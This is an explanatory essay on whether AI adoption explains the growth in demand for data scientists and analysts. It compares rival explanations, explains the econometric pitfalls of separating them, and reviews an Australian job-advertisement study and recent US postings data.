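# Does Rising Demand for Data Scientists and Data Analysts Reflect Firms' Adoption of AI?

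## What data scientists and analysts do, and why AI is said to raise demand for them

Data scientists and data analysts turn an organisation's records, such as sales, payments and website visits, into information that people can act on. Employers have sought more of both for over a decade, and people often attribute the rise to artificial intelligence (AI), reasoning that firms adopting AI need data and therefore staff who can handle it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) estimates that the US had 262,440 data scientists in May 2025, only about one in every 590 wage and salary jobs.

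### The occupations

Civil Service Careers' *Data*, a British government recruitment page, divides the work roughly into three jobs. Analysts look for patterns and report them, engineers build the systems that carry and store the data, and data scientists build models and tools. A model here is a formula or program that uses what a firm knows about a case to estimate something the firm doesn't know, such as whether a customer will pay. In machine learning, the computer sets the numbers in the formula itself by working through past cases.

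The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines data scientists as people who use programming languages and visualisation software to turn raw data into meaningful information, applying methods that include data mining and machine learning. It classifies statisticians separately. Machine learning is only part of the job. The British civil service's role description, the Government Digital and Data Profession's *Data scientist*, mentions it as one example of a statistical technique and also lists duties such as exploring data and making recommendations.

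Data analysts mostly use simpler methods than data scientists. Skills England's *Data analyst*, the official English standard for the occupation, gives the examples of a retail analyst who breaks down sales figures to advise on product placement and a hospital analyst who looks into waiting times. Analysts typically produce dashboards and reports. The standard also includes some predictive analytics, so the two jobs overlap, and employers choose how to divide them.

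AI spending may go to data engineers and machine learning engineers instead of data scientists and analysts. Data engineers build the systems that collect data and convert it into a form that analysts and data scientists can use, according to the Institute for Apprenticeships' *Data engineer* (2023). Machine learning engineers, like data scientists, build models, but much of their work comes afterwards. According to the Institute for Apprenticeships' *Machine learning engineer* (2024), they put models into live use, monitor their accuracy and update them, turning to data scientists for analytical guidance and to data engineers for data preparation. The term "data occupations" covers data scientists and data analysts but neither kind of engineer.

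These job titles are new and still changing. The British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) added "analytics engineer" and "machine learning engineer" to its official list of roles in August 2024. The Ministry of Justice was already recruiting analytics engineers by then, according to CDDO's *How we’re continuously improving the Digital and Data Capability Framework* (2024). Two years later, the Government Digital and Data Profession (2026) renamed the "data ethicist" role "data and artificial intelligence (AI) ethicist", according to its release notes.

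American statistics have no separate category for data analysts. The closest is the business intelligence analyst, whom O*NET OnLine, the US government's occupational database, describes as someone who queries stores of data and produces periodic reports. That job is classified under the data scientists' occupational code, and O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* repeats the data scientists' employment total of 262,440 for it. That total therefore includes people who may never train models as well as those who do.

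### One task, from raw records to a decision

Among the tasks in O*NET OnLine's *Data Scientists* is work on models that predict attrition, meaning the loss of customers or staff. Suppose a mobile phone company sees more customers cancelling and wants to know which of them to offer a discount. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

1. A manager and an analyst settle the question. Does a customer who moves to a cheaper plan count as lost? Lost within what period? Nobody needs a model for this, and a careless answer spoils everything after it.
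2. A data engineer brings together billing records, call-centre logs and contract dates, which sit in separate systems, and sets up a process that refreshes them every night. No model.
3. An analyst or data scientist cleans the result: deletes duplicates, matches two accounts to one person, works out what a blank field means. No model.
4. The analyst counts cancellations by month, region and plan, and finds that customers whose introductory price has just ended leave at three times the usual rate. This goes on a dashboard. Still no model, only arithmetic.
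5. A data scientist takes last year's customers, with what the company knew about each of them on a certain date and whether each one left in the following three months, and trains a model to estimate the probability of leaving. The data scientist then tests it on customers whose records played no part in the training.
6. A machine learning engineer connects the model to the live records, so that every customer gets a fresh score each night, and watches for the accuracy to drop, as it may well do when a rival cuts its prices.
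7. The manager decides who gets the offer.

The last step needs both the model's output and an estimate of how often the offer works. Suppose each offer costs £20, keeping a customer is worth £200, and one in four customers who would have left stays because of the offer. For a customer whose probability of leaving is *p*, the expected gain is *p* × 0.25 × £200, or £50*p*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.4. The model estimates *p*, but the one-in-four figure has to come from elsewhere, ideally a trial in which the company makes the offer to a random group of customers and an analyst compares them with the rest.

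The company could also have stopped at step 4 and sent the discount to everyone whose introductory price was about to end. That would have been a good use of data, and it would have required an analyst and an engineer but no AI.

### What AI adoption asks of a firm's staff

AI adoption means a firm's use of AI in its own operations. A bank that scores every loan application with its own model qualifies, and under a loose definition so does a design studio where two people use a chatbot. Readers therefore need to know the survey question to interpret an adoption figure.

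Until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, business AI was mainly *predictive machine learning*, in which models learn from past data to forecast a quantity or sort cases into classes. The phone company's model is an example. *Generative AI* produces text, code or images, and now includes agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Many firms use both, but the two require very different things from staff.

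The stages of building a predictive model, as listed in BPP University's training syllabus *Level 6 AI Engineer* (2025), are setting the objective, preparing the data, training, testing, deployment, monitoring and updating. A firm that builds a model in-house uses its own historical data. Nobody outside a phone company, for example, has its cancellation records or knows that one spring's figures are wrong because of a billing fault. Somebody therefore has to do this work for each firm, and usually for each new question, and the monitoring continues for as long as the model is in use.

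The vendor of a chatbot subscription has already gathered the data, trained the model and tested it, once for all its customers. The buyer needs licences, rules about confidential material and perhaps an afternoon of staff training, so a law firm can give every lawyer a chatbot without hiring any data scientists.

There are exceptions. A firm can buy predictive AI ready-made, such as a fraud score inside its payment software, and a firm that builds its own generative tools needs technical staff. In 2026, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) advertised for a senior engineer in a team that builds and runs AI products for use across government. Because that vacancy was for an engineer, it would not add to a count of data scientists and analysts.

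Generative AI can also do some of an analyst's work, such as writing a database query or drawing a chart. Economists call a technology a *complement* to a kind of worker if using it raises demand for those workers, and a *substitute* if using it lowers that demand. Predictive machine learning looks like a complement to data scientists almost by definition. Whether generative AI is a complement or a substitute is an open question, and the answer could well differ between data scientists and data analysts.

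### The strong claim and the weak one

The strong form of the AI explanation is that firms' adoption of AI caused *most* of the growth in demand for data occupations, while the weak form is that it caused *some* of it. Which form is true depends on how much demand would have grown without AI. Suppose demand rose from 100 to 300 jobs. If it would have reached 150 without AI, then AI accounts for 150 of the 200 extra jobs, and the strong form is true. If it would have reached 280, then AI accounts for 20 of them, and only the weak form is true.

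The weak form of the claim, that AI adoption explains some of the rising demand, is hard to deny, since one phone company hiring one data scientist to build one model is enough to make it true. Some proponents claim no more than this. *Adaptively selecting occupations to detect skill shortages from online job ads* (Dawson, Rizoiu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI adoption could explain "some portion" of growing Australian demand. The question worth debating is how large that portion is.

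In the strong form of the claim, the cause and the effect overlap. The official American definition of a data scientist already includes machine learning, so firms often adopt AI by hiring one. Some of the correlation between AI adoption and data hiring therefore exists by definition and doesn't show that adoption leads to hiring.

There are three main rivals to the AI explanation:

- Firms may want more data staff because they have more data, which is the view in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists*, where the reasons for expected growth are the volume of data and the appetite for decisions based on it, with no mention of AI.
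- The business cycle may lift data hiring along with everyone else's; ADP Research, part of a payroll company, found that data scientists' pay rose 7.8 per cent a year in 2022 and 2023, when Americans were quitting jobs in large numbers, and considerably more slowly as the labour market settled in 2024 and 2025.
- Some of the growth may consist of old jobs under new names, or of jobs that statisticians have begun to count differently.

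### Demand, postings, hires and employment

All of these are explanations of *labour demand*: how many workers of a kind employers want at a given wage. Nobody observes that directly. What researchers can observe is *job postings*, which are advertisements for vacancies, usually online; *hires*, which are people starting jobs; and *employment*, which is the number of people in the occupation at a given moment. Hires and employment fit together in a simple sum:

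employment at the end of the year = employment at the start + hires − departures + existing staff whom employers move or retitle into the occupation

Each of the four measures can rise while the others stay put.

Demand can rise without more job postings if a firm retrains its own analysts or recruits through an agency. It can also rise without more employment, at least for a while, if no more qualified people are available and employers bid up pay for the existing ones.

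Job postings can rise even when demand for workers hasn't. If data scientists start changing employers more often, each departure may produce a new advertisement for the same job. Online postings can also rise because employers move their advertising from newspapers and agencies to websites. And a posting leads to no hire if nobody suitable applies.

Employers can hire many people in an occupation that grows slowly, because most of the hires may be replacements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 23,400 openings for data scientists a year from 2024 to 2034, or 234,000 over the decade, compared with 82,500 additional jobs. If every opening led to one hire, nearly two-thirds of the hires would replace someone who had left.

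Finally, employment can rise with no change in hires if fewer people leave. It can also rise with no change in demand if the supply of workers grows. For example, if universities produce many more data science graduates and starting pay falls, firms will hire more of them at the lower wage, even though they would hire no more than before at the old wage.

Measures taken at the same time can therefore point in different directions without any being wrong. In December 2025, the trade journalist Buntz (2025) described a cooling market for AI and data jobs in *Here's what the 2025 R&D job market actually looks like*, while the official long-term outlook for data scientists remained strong. The article was about hiring that year, whereas the outlook was about employment a decade later. Official American employment estimates are also slow to reflect changes because they pool surveys from a three-year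 period (November 2022 to May 2025 for the latest).

### What depends on the answer

Training policy is the most obvious case. Galeano, Hodge and Ruder (2025), in *By Degree(s)*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, looked at AI skills in job postings partly to help workers choose courses and colleges set curricula. They note that employers may ask for AI skills because more of their staff build AI or because more of their staff use it. A course in training and testing models suits the builders but would be of little use to most users. If data jobs are growing because firms have more data, database work, data cleaning and plain statistics are safer to teach, whatever happens to AI. If the growth comes from the business cycle, a college that expands its data science degree in a boom may produce its graduates in a slump. And if employers have mostly been renaming jobs, there may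 be few new jobs for those graduates.

The answer also determines whether data hiring can measure how far AI has spread. Job postings are convenient for this because they appear daily and usually name the employer. But counting data hires would wrongly classify a retailer that hires five analysts to build dashboards as an AI adopter, and would miss a law firm that gives every employee a chatbot. Missed adopters have probably become more common since late 2022, as firms get more of their AI by subscription.

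## What each explanation predicts

Dawson and colleagues suggested AI adoption and firms' growing access to data as possible reasons for the rise in Australian demand, but left open how much each had contributed. Counting advertisements could hardly have settled this, because a bank with a new machine learning system and a bank that has just moved ten years of paper records into a database may advertise for the same person in the same words. Telling the explanations apart requires tracing how each would lead to a vacancy and finding where their predictions differ.

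### How AI adoption could create or remove data jobs

Economists usually work out what a technology does to jobs by breaking them into tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews a framework in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. When AI improves, the firm moves some tasks to machines and needs fewer people for them (the *displacement effect*). But its costs also fall, so it can lower its prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that machines still can't do (the *productivity effect*). New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before, and *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls the resulting demand for labour the *reinstatement effect*. *AI and jobs* gives data scientists as an example of such new work.

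Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, turn this into a model of a single workplace. AI there needs two inputs in fixed proportions: software and machines that the firm buys, and in-house staff who program, operate and maintain them. Extra software without extra staff produces nothing. When AI improves, hiring of these AI staff rises in proportion to the workplace's *exposure*, the share of its tasks that AI has newly become able to do at a profit. For everyone else, the model gives

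proportional change in employment = [−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × exposure

where ε is how strongly sales respond to a lower price, ρ is how far lower costs feed through into the price, and π is the proportion by which AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over. The −1 is displacement, and the rest is the productivity effect. Take an invented firm with an exposure of 10 per cent, a cost saving of 30 per cent and full feed-through (ρ = 1). If a price cut of 1 per cent raises its sales by 3 per cent, employment of its other staff falls by 4 per cent. If the same price cut raises sales by 5 per cent, their employment grows by 2 per cent.

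Either case can apply to data staff. A firm that adopts a fraud model must also add data scientists to maintain it. The formula applies to an analyst who spends most of the week writing database queries that a chatbot could write, and the result may well be negative.

How AI's abilities are spread across the job also matters. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), workers can shift their time away from the tasks that AI takes over. If AI writes the queries and does little else, the analyst has more time to interpret the results and may become more valuable to the firm. The analyst can't make this kind of shift if AI is moderately good at every part of the job.

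According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, AI raises the wage for a job when it removes the easy parts, because fewer people can do the work that remains, and lowers the wage when it removes the expert parts, because more people can apply. AI could therefore cause analysts' pay to fall while their numbers rise, but an increase in graduates would produce the same pattern.

### How the other explanations work

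**More data.** Abis and Veldkamp (2022), in *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production*, describe a chain with two links. Data managers clean and organise raw records, and analysts then combine the organised data with their own labour to produce knowledge, using either older statistical methods or AI. In symbols, K = T × D^α × L^(1−α), where K is knowledge, T is productivity, D is organised data, L is analysts' labour and α is a number between 0 and 1. A firm hires analysts until the last one adds only as much as the wage, w:

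(1 − α) × T × (D/L)^α = w

If T and w are fixed, D/L must be fixed too. A firm that doubles its organised data therefore wants twice as many analysts at the same wage, even if none of them uses AI. The chain also implies that the firm hires data managers (or engineers) before most of its analysts. Because data goes out of date, the firm needs some data managers just to keep its stock of data from shrinking.

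If **the business cycle** alone explained the rising demand for data scientists and analysts, that demand would rise and fall with demand for other workers, because firms hire more of almost everyone when sales are strong and borrowing is cheap. A rise that lasted through several booms and slumps would need another cause.

Recessions can also change which workers firms want. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) compared American metropolitan areas and found that employers' skill requirements rose more where the Great Recession of 2007–09 had hit harder. The difference persisted to the end of 2015 and was accompanied by more capital investment. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession sped up a technological change already under way. A longer list of technical skills in a job advertisement could therefore result from a slump, from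 new technology, or from a slump that sped up its adoption.

Experience requirements may help distinguish between the explanations. Employers who can't find enough people tend to settle for less experience, while those with plenty of applicants don't have that reason to lower their requirements. Dawson and colleagues found that the minimum experience required in Australian advertisements for data scientists fell by almost a year after 2012, which they interpreted as a sign of shortage.

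**Relabelling.** If a company renames its 40 reporting analysts "data analysts", its count of data jobs rises by 40 and its count of reporting jobs falls by 40, but nobody's work changes. Differences in vocabulary between industries also distort job counts. Abis and Veldkamp point out that a retailer might use the title "online marketing expert" for work that an investment firm would give to an "analyst". Official categories can also hide real growth. When Dawson and colleagues did their study, the Australian classification grouped data scientists, data analysts and data engineers under "ICT Business Analysts".

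Counting tasks as well as titles can reveal relabelling. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) counts both in Chinese job advertisements. It finds that occupations exposed to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, shrank, while the tasks they contained declined far more slowly because other occupations contained those tasks too. Relabelling in data work would produce the opposite pattern, with data titles multiplying while data tasks across all advertisements barely grew. Task counts still don't identify the cause, and the paper warns that the Chinese pattern is equally consistent with a cycle in demand and with technology.

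**Worker supply.** Extra graduates push wages down, whereas higher demand pushes them up. As *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) sets out in its model of automation, demand and supply together determine both wages and employment, so neither figure is enough alone. For small changes, a rough formula recovers the shift in demand:

growth in demand at a given wage = growth in employment + η × growth in the wage

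Here η is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when the wage rises by 1 per cent. Suppose η is 1 and employment of data scientists grows by 30 per cent (both figures are invented). If their pay rises by 5 per cent relative to other graduates' pay, demand has grown by about 35 per cent. If their relative pay falls by 10 per cent, demand has grown by about 20 per cent. If it falls by 30 per cent, the whole increase in employment comes from supply.

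### The predictions side by side

The last column of the table lists explanations that share a prediction. Evidence on that point can't separate them.

| | AI adoption | More data | Business cycle | Relabelling | Worker supply | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When growth starts | When usable AI arrives: the 2010s for machine learning, after 2022 for generative AI | As records become digital, often before AI | In each recovery | When a title becomes popular or a classification changes | A few years after courses expand | AI and data, for growth in the 2010s |
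| Where it appears | Firms whose tasks AI can do | Firms with many records, with or without AI | Most industries, especially cyclical ones | Firms where older analyst titles shrink | Firms that recruit from expanding universities | AI and data, in banking and online retail |
| Skills requested | Machine learning, if the firm builds its own models | Databases, data cleaning, dashboards | Much the same mix; more skills in a slump | The same skills under a new title | Much the same mix | AI and data, for statistics and programming; AI and the cycle, for longer lists of skills |
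| Wages, relative to similar jobs | Up if AI is a complement; down if it is a substitute or opens the job to more people | Up | Little lasting change | No change for the same person; the average may move | Down | AI and data, if up; AI and supply, if down |
| In a slump | Growth slows but continues | Growth slows but continues | Hiring falls | Renaming can continue | Numbers hold up better as pay falls | AI and data |
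| Hiring and AI adoption | After adoption, or shortly before it if the firm builds its own AI | Before adoption, or without it | No fixed order | No fixed order | Before adoption, if staff make it easier | AI, data and supply, if before |

The AI and data explanations have the same prediction in every row of the table. Wages are a good test between the supply and data explanations, and a slump is a good test between the business cycle and either AI or data, but neither helps much to distinguish AI from data. Firms that have one without the other are more useful for that. An insurer with a lot of data and no AI should still be adding analysts if data is the cause. If AI is the cause, hiring should be concentrated among firms that have adopted it, even compared with non-adopters that hold just as much data.

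Timing helps a little to distinguish the explanations. Acemoglu and colleagues found that US job advertisements for AI specialists grew rapidly from 2010 and accelerated around 2015–16, so growth in data jobs well before then is hard to attribute to machine learning.

### What happens when data is left out

Most firms don't publish how much data they hold, so researchers often compare AI adopters with other firms without knowing it. A simple model shows what this does to the result. Let a firm's demand for data workers be

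H = a + bA + gD + cC + u

where A is 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, D is its data, C is the state of the business cycle, u is everything else and a is a constant. H and D are in logarithms, so b = 0.1 means that adoption raises demand by about 10 per cent, and g = 0.5 means that 10 per cent more data raises it by about 5 per cent.

A researcher with no measure of D compares firms in a single year. Assume that the cycle affects them all equally, so that C drops out. The estimated effect of adoption is the covariance of A and H (how far they move together) divided by the variance of A (how much A itself varies). Putting the equation for H into that fraction gives

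Cov(A,H)/Var(A) = b + g × Cov(A,D)/Var(A) + Cov(A,u)/Var(A)

If the other influences in u have nothing to do with adoption, the last term shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and the estimate tends to

b + g × Cov(A,D)/Var(A)

The second part is *omitted-variable bias*, which does not shrink as more firms are added. Because A is either 0 or 1, the ratio Cov(A,D)/Var(A) is the difference in average D between adopters and non-adopters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that b is 0.1, g is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.4, so adopters hold about 50% more data than other firms. The estimate then tends to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, three times the true effect.

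The bias can also be negative. Many firms that adopt generative AI by subscription, such as small law practices, may have less data than the average firm. With a ratio of −0.2, the estimate is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so it misses a real effect.

Researchers often add firm fixed effects, which remove all stable differences between firms, such as a bank always having more data than a construction firm. Fixed effects don't account for a bank whose data grew in the same years it adopted AI, which is probably the more common problem.

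Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, give a real example where the missing variable is interest rates. They studied unemployment risk across 22 broad groups of American occupations. When they left out interest rates, the risk for occupations exposed to large language models appeared to rise after ChatGPT's release, and the increase was large and highly significant. When they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates, the apparent effect of the release was no longer significant and explained almost none of the variation. Interest rates had started to rise eight months before the release. The study is about job loss, not the hiring of data staff, but a comparison of data hiring before and after November 2022 could easily go wrong in the same way.

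Measuring the missing variable doesn't always solve the problem, because that variable may be too closely correlated with AI. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between British occupations' *exposure* to generative AI and how easily people can do the job from home. Only about a third of the variation in exposure (1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33) is then left for estimating a separate effect of AI. Data analysis is the kind of work that scores high on both exposure and ease of working from home.

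Adding D to the comparison can be a mistake, because a firm may start collecting data *because* it has adopted AI. If adoption caused the entire difference of 0.4, the extra analysts who handle that data are part of AI's effect, and 0.3 is the right answer. A researcher who controlled for data would then report 0.1 and miss two-thirds of the effect. The estimate of 0.3 is three times too high when adopters had more data for reasons unrelated to AI, as the example has assumed so far.

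### When data staff lead to AI

Hiring can also cause adoption (*reverse causation*). In *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) surveyed more than 30,000 American factories about predictive analytics, which includes simpler forecasting as well as machine learning. The benefits went almost entirely to factories with a lot of computer equipment, a well-educated workforce or a production process designed for a steady flow. They add that factories that already have computing infrastructure may also have better data, which would give them an advantage in analytics. On this evidence, a firm with good data staff has more to gain from AI than a firm without them, and is presumably more likely to adopt it.

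Even if AI has no effect on hiring, a regression of data staff on AI use will show a positive effect if having more data staff leads firms to use more AI. Suppose each extra unit of data staff raises a firm's AI use by 0.3 units. Then data staff is H = u and AI use is A = 0.3u + v, where u is whatever determines data staff, v is everything else that affects AI use, and the two are unrelated, with a variance of 1 each. The covariance of A and H is 0.3 and the variance of A is 0.3² + 1 = 1.09, so the estimated effect of AI on hiring is 0.3/1.09, or about 0.28.

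Worker supply can start the same process. Hampole and colleagues give the example of two banks, State Street and BNY Mellon. Suppose State Street recruits more from Boston University than BNY Mellon does. If Boston University begins to produce more AI graduates than the university where BNY Mellon usually recruits, AI becomes cheaper for State Street to adopt. They use such differences to isolate adoption that doesn't depend on a firm's own growth prospects, and then estimate how it affects the firm. The method would be riskier for a study of data hiring, because a university that produces more AI specialists probably also produces more data scientists, and State Street might hire them whether or not it adopted AI.

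An obvious test is whether firms hired data staff before or after they adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply a similar test to productivity and find that it improved only after factories adopted predictive analytics. The test is weaker for hiring, because a factory can't gain from a forecasting model before it has one, but it can recruit the people who will build it. If a firm hires data staff a year before it adopts AI, they could have led it to adopt AI, or it could have hired them because it already planned to.

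Some studies can't show whether adoption or hiring came first. Acemoglu and colleagues identify adopters by their advertisements for AI specialists, so adoption and hiring are the same event in their data. The order is also harder to interpret because, as Frank and colleagues point out, firms may hire for the AI they expect to have. They also cite an experiment, however, in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities changed their beliefs about automation but not their hiring plans.

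### When AI and data are worth more together

The equation for H adds the effect of AI to the effect of data, as if each worked alone. Abis and Veldkamp suggest otherwise. Imagine a firm's data arranged from the easiest to use to the hardest, perhaps from sales totals to recordings of customers' phone calls. Once analysts with older methods have used the easy part, the next piece is worth very little to them. With AI it is worth more. In the equation, this means an extra term:

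H = a + bA + gD + kAD + cC + u

The effect of adoption is now b + kD, so it is larger in firms with more data. The effect of data is g for a firm without AI and g + k for a firm with it.

This prevents credit from being divided cleanly between AI and data growth, even when all the numbers are known. An invented retailer has 100 data staff. If only its data grew, it would want 140. If it only adopted AI, it would want 110, because the AI would have little data to work on. With both, it wants 250, which is 150 new jobs. Without AI it would have wanted 140 staff, so AI accounts for 110 of the new jobs, and the strong form of the AI explanation is true. But without the growth in data it would have wanted 110, so data accounts for 140 of them. Each caused most of the increase in jobs, and the two shares add up to 167 per cent.

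The overlap is the 100 jobs that exist only because the retailer has both data and AI. Splitting them equally would give AI 60 of the new jobs and data 90, but that is an accounting rule. Even with perfect records of the retailer's hiring, data and AI, no one could show that an equal split was more correct than any other.

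## Evidence from job advertisements

Before AI became a common explanation for the demand for data staff, big data was one. Dawson and colleagues cite *The Fourth Paradigm*, a 2009 book from Microsoft Research, for the view that the capacity to collect and store information had far outstripped the capacity to analyse it. They list the McKinsey Global Institute's *Big data* (2011) among the claims of skill shortages that followed. In this account, firms already have the records but lack people who can analyse them. Employers also put "Big Data" in job titles, and for a study published in 2018, Gardiner and colleagues collected 1,216 such advertisements from the job site Indeed.

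*The Quant Crunch* (2017), by the data company Burning Glass Technologies with IBM and the Business-Higher Education Forum, forecast that American postings for data science and analytics jobs would grow by 15 per cent by 2020. Even if all of that growth came after 2017, it is less than 5 per cent a year, which is modest compared with the "disrupting the job market" described in the report's subtitle. By 2019, when Dawson and colleagues published their study, AI adoption had been added to access to data as a possible cause of rising demand.

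### How Dawson and colleagues identified data jobs

Burning Glass, now called Lightcast, copies ads from job websites. It gave Dawson and colleagues more than 6.7 million Australian ads from January 2012 to February 2019. The data included each ad's occupation and listed skills, from a vocabulary of over 11,000 skills. To decide which occupations counted as data work, they started from five "seed" skills (artificial intelligence, big data, data mining, data science and machine learning) and looked for other skills that tend to accompany them.

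Simply counting how often two skills appear together doesn't work, because about a quarter of all the ads mention communication skills, which therefore accompany everything. The method begins by comparing a skill's weight in one ad with its weight in the whole collection:

relevance of a skill to an ad = (its share of the skills in that ad) ÷ (its share of all skill mentions in all ads)

A skill counts for an ad if this ratio is above 1. In an ad with ten skills, each has a share of 10 per cent. If machine learning makes up 0.1 per cent of all mentions (an invented figure), its ratio in that ad is 100. If communication skills make up 3 per cent, their ratio is still 3.3, so a common skill easily passes in a short ad. The next formula does more to hold common skills back:

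similarity of two skills = (ads in which both count) ÷ (ads in which the more common one counts)

Suppose Python counts in 10,000 ads, TensorFlow (a machine learning toolkit) counts in 500, and both count in 400. Python counts in four out of five TensorFlow ads, but the similarity between the two skills is 400/10,000, or 0.04. A skill that counts in a million ads will almost always have a low similarity to a much rarer skill.

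Dawson and colleagues took the 300 skills most similar to each seed, merged the lists into one of 589 skills, ranked these by average similarity and used their own judgement to stop at the top 150. Machine learning came first, SQL, the standard language for querying databases, came 68th, and economics came last. They classed an occupation as data work if these 150 skills made up more than 15 per cent of the skill mentions in its ads. They also used judgement to set this cutoff. Web developers fell just below it, and Dawson and colleagues doubted that they were data workers.

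Twenty-three occupations qualified, with a total of 306,577 ads, or nearly 5 per cent of the collection. About 61 per cent of those ads were for software developers and computer systems engineers. The study sorts the occupations into four categories. The "Data Analysts" category consists mostly of ads for data analysts (34,520 of 37,686). The category called "Data Scientists and Advanced Analysts", or "Data Scientists" for short, is much more mixed.

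| Occupation in the "Data Scientists" category | Ads, 2012 to February 2019 | Share of category |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 2,535 | 28% |
| Data scientist | 2,388 | 27% |
| Economist | 2,127 | 24% |
| Financial quantitative analyst | 947 | 11% |
| Physicist | 423 | 5% |
| Biostatistician | 270 | 3% |
| Four others, including data engineer | 232 | 3% |

Economists and statisticians account for 4,662 of the 8,922 ads, or 52 per cent, and data scientists for about half as many.

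Two of the five seeds are "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning", so an occupation could qualify as data work partly because its ads listed AI skills. Finding AI skills in these occupations' ads is therefore not evidence that AI caused their growth. The method also favours occupations that took up AI during the period, because it measures skills over all seven years together. Data analysts might well have qualified without AI skills, since the 150 skills include SQL and several dashboard programs.

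### How fast the ads grew

Ads in the "Data Scientists" category grew by an average of 28 per cent a year and those in the "Data Analysts" category by 13 per cent. All Australian ads grew by 10 per cent, probably in part because employers were moving their advertising online. Dividing by the growth of all ads removes whatever affected every job equally:

- "Data Scientists": 1.28/1.10 = 1.16, or about 16 per cent a year faster than the market
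- "Data Analysts": 1.13/1.10 = 1.03, or slightly under 3 per cent a year faster

Over six years at those rates, the first category's share of all ads would grow about two and a half times, and the second's by less than a fifth. The analyst category had more than four times as many ads as the other. Most of the advertised data jobs in Australia were therefore in a category that grew only a little faster than jobs in general. (The division doesn't remove the business cycle, because data jobs may respond to it more strongly than the average job.)

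The 28 per cent growth rate covers a category of ten occupations, of which data scientists make up only 27 per cent, so it doesn't measure growth in ads for data scientists alone. If ads for the other nine occupations had grown only as fast as the market, ads for data scientists would have had to grow by roughly 75 per cent a year to lift the whole category by 28 per cent. That is possible for a young job title, but growing demand for statisticians or economists could also have contributed.

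Dawson and colleagues also looked at pay and requirements to find out whether Australia had a shortage of these workers. Advertised salaries in both categories were higher than in the overall market, and the gap was growing, which points to higher demand rather than a larger supply of workers. Employers asked for considerably more education in the "Data Scientists" category than elsewhere, which limits how fast new workers can enter it. The experience they required in that category fell by almost a year but was still just above the market average, while for data analysts it dropped below the average after 2016.

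Their last indicator is how hard the number of ads is to predict. They trained Prophet, a forecasting program from Facebook, on 1,186 days of ads and had it forecast the next 365 days, then repeated this 365 times, moving forward a day each time. The forecasts for the "Data Scientists" category were relatively poor, which they interpreted as another sign of fast-changing demand. A simpler explanation is that the category averaged only three to four ads a day. If the forecast is three ads and six appear, the error is 50%, whether or not demand is changing.

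They concluded that there was a strong case for a shortage, but they had no independent measure of shortages to check it against. A follow-up, *Predicting Skill Shortages in Labor Markets* (2020), compared similar indicators with the Australian government's historical list of shortage occupations, but warned that the list has important limitations.

### Where AI came into the explanation

Dawson and colleagues split the seven years into three periods. Until April 2014, ads of all kinds were increasing, and "Data Scientists" was the only one of the four categories to grow faster than the market. From then until late 2017, overall growth slowed, while underemployment (people with jobs who want more hours) rose from just above 7 per cent to just below 9 per cent. Growth in ads for data scientists and analysts also slowed but remained faster than in the other two categories. In the last period,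 to February 2019, ads in general stagnated or grew slightly, while the two data categories continued to grow, though more slowly than before.

Growth in a weak labour market is some evidence against the business cycle as the explanation, but not strong evidence, because unemployment was falling while underemployment rose, and the total number of ads was still growing. Dawson and colleagues also suggest that the share of jobs advertised online may have reached its maximum by late 2017. If so, the growth after that can't come from employers moving online, which makes it the study's clearest evidence of demand, although it was also the slowest growth in the study.

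Dawson and colleagues bring up AI adoption and access to data as explanations only when they discuss their results. They cite a McKinsey report as a sign that Australian firms were adopting AI, but they tested neither explanation. They had no record of which employers used AI or how much data any employer held, so they couldn't check whether a disproportionate share of the ads came from employers that used AI or held a lot of data.

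An appendix to the study lists the 20 skills that grew fastest in the ads for the 23 occupations. The list is some indirect evidence, since building machine learning models should require different skills from handling more data. Six of the skills are machine learning methods or tools, such as TensorFlow (283 per cent a year) and deep learning (201 per cent). Eight are for storing, moving or processing large amounts of data, such as Apache Spark (271 per cent). Three are programs for analysis and dashboards, and the others are blockchain, the "internet of things" and DevOps, a way of running software projects. The most requested data skill was consistently SQL, which firms need whether or not they use AI.

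The ads seem to show growth in both AI and data skills, with neither clearly ahead. The growth rates favour new tools because each is measured from the skill's first appearance in the ads, when the numbers were tiny. Blockchain, first recorded in 2016, has the highest rate, at 616 per cent. The rates also cover all 23 occupations, and most of the ads were for software and systems engineers.

### Data postings in 2025 and 2026

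American postings for data jobs are well below their pre-pandemic level. *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026), by the job site Indeed's research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, reports that postings in its "data & analytics" category were 40.1 per cent lower on 23 January 2026 than in February 2020, while all postings were 4.4 per cent higher. This implies that the category's share of all postings fell by about 43 per cent (0.599/1.044 ≈ 0.57). Over the last year of that period, postings in the category fell by 10.1 per cent and all postings by 5.9 per cent. At the end of June 2026, all postings were 1 per cent above their February 2020 level, but Indeed Hiring Lab still listed data analysis among the fields that were down by roughly 30 per cent or more.

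According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), postings for technology and mathematics jobs, a group that includes data scientists, more than doubled between February 2020 and their peak in early 2022. By July 2025 they were 36 per cent below their February 2020 level. Nearly half of the drop from the peak came before the release of ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started the decline, though it may have helped to prevent a recovery.

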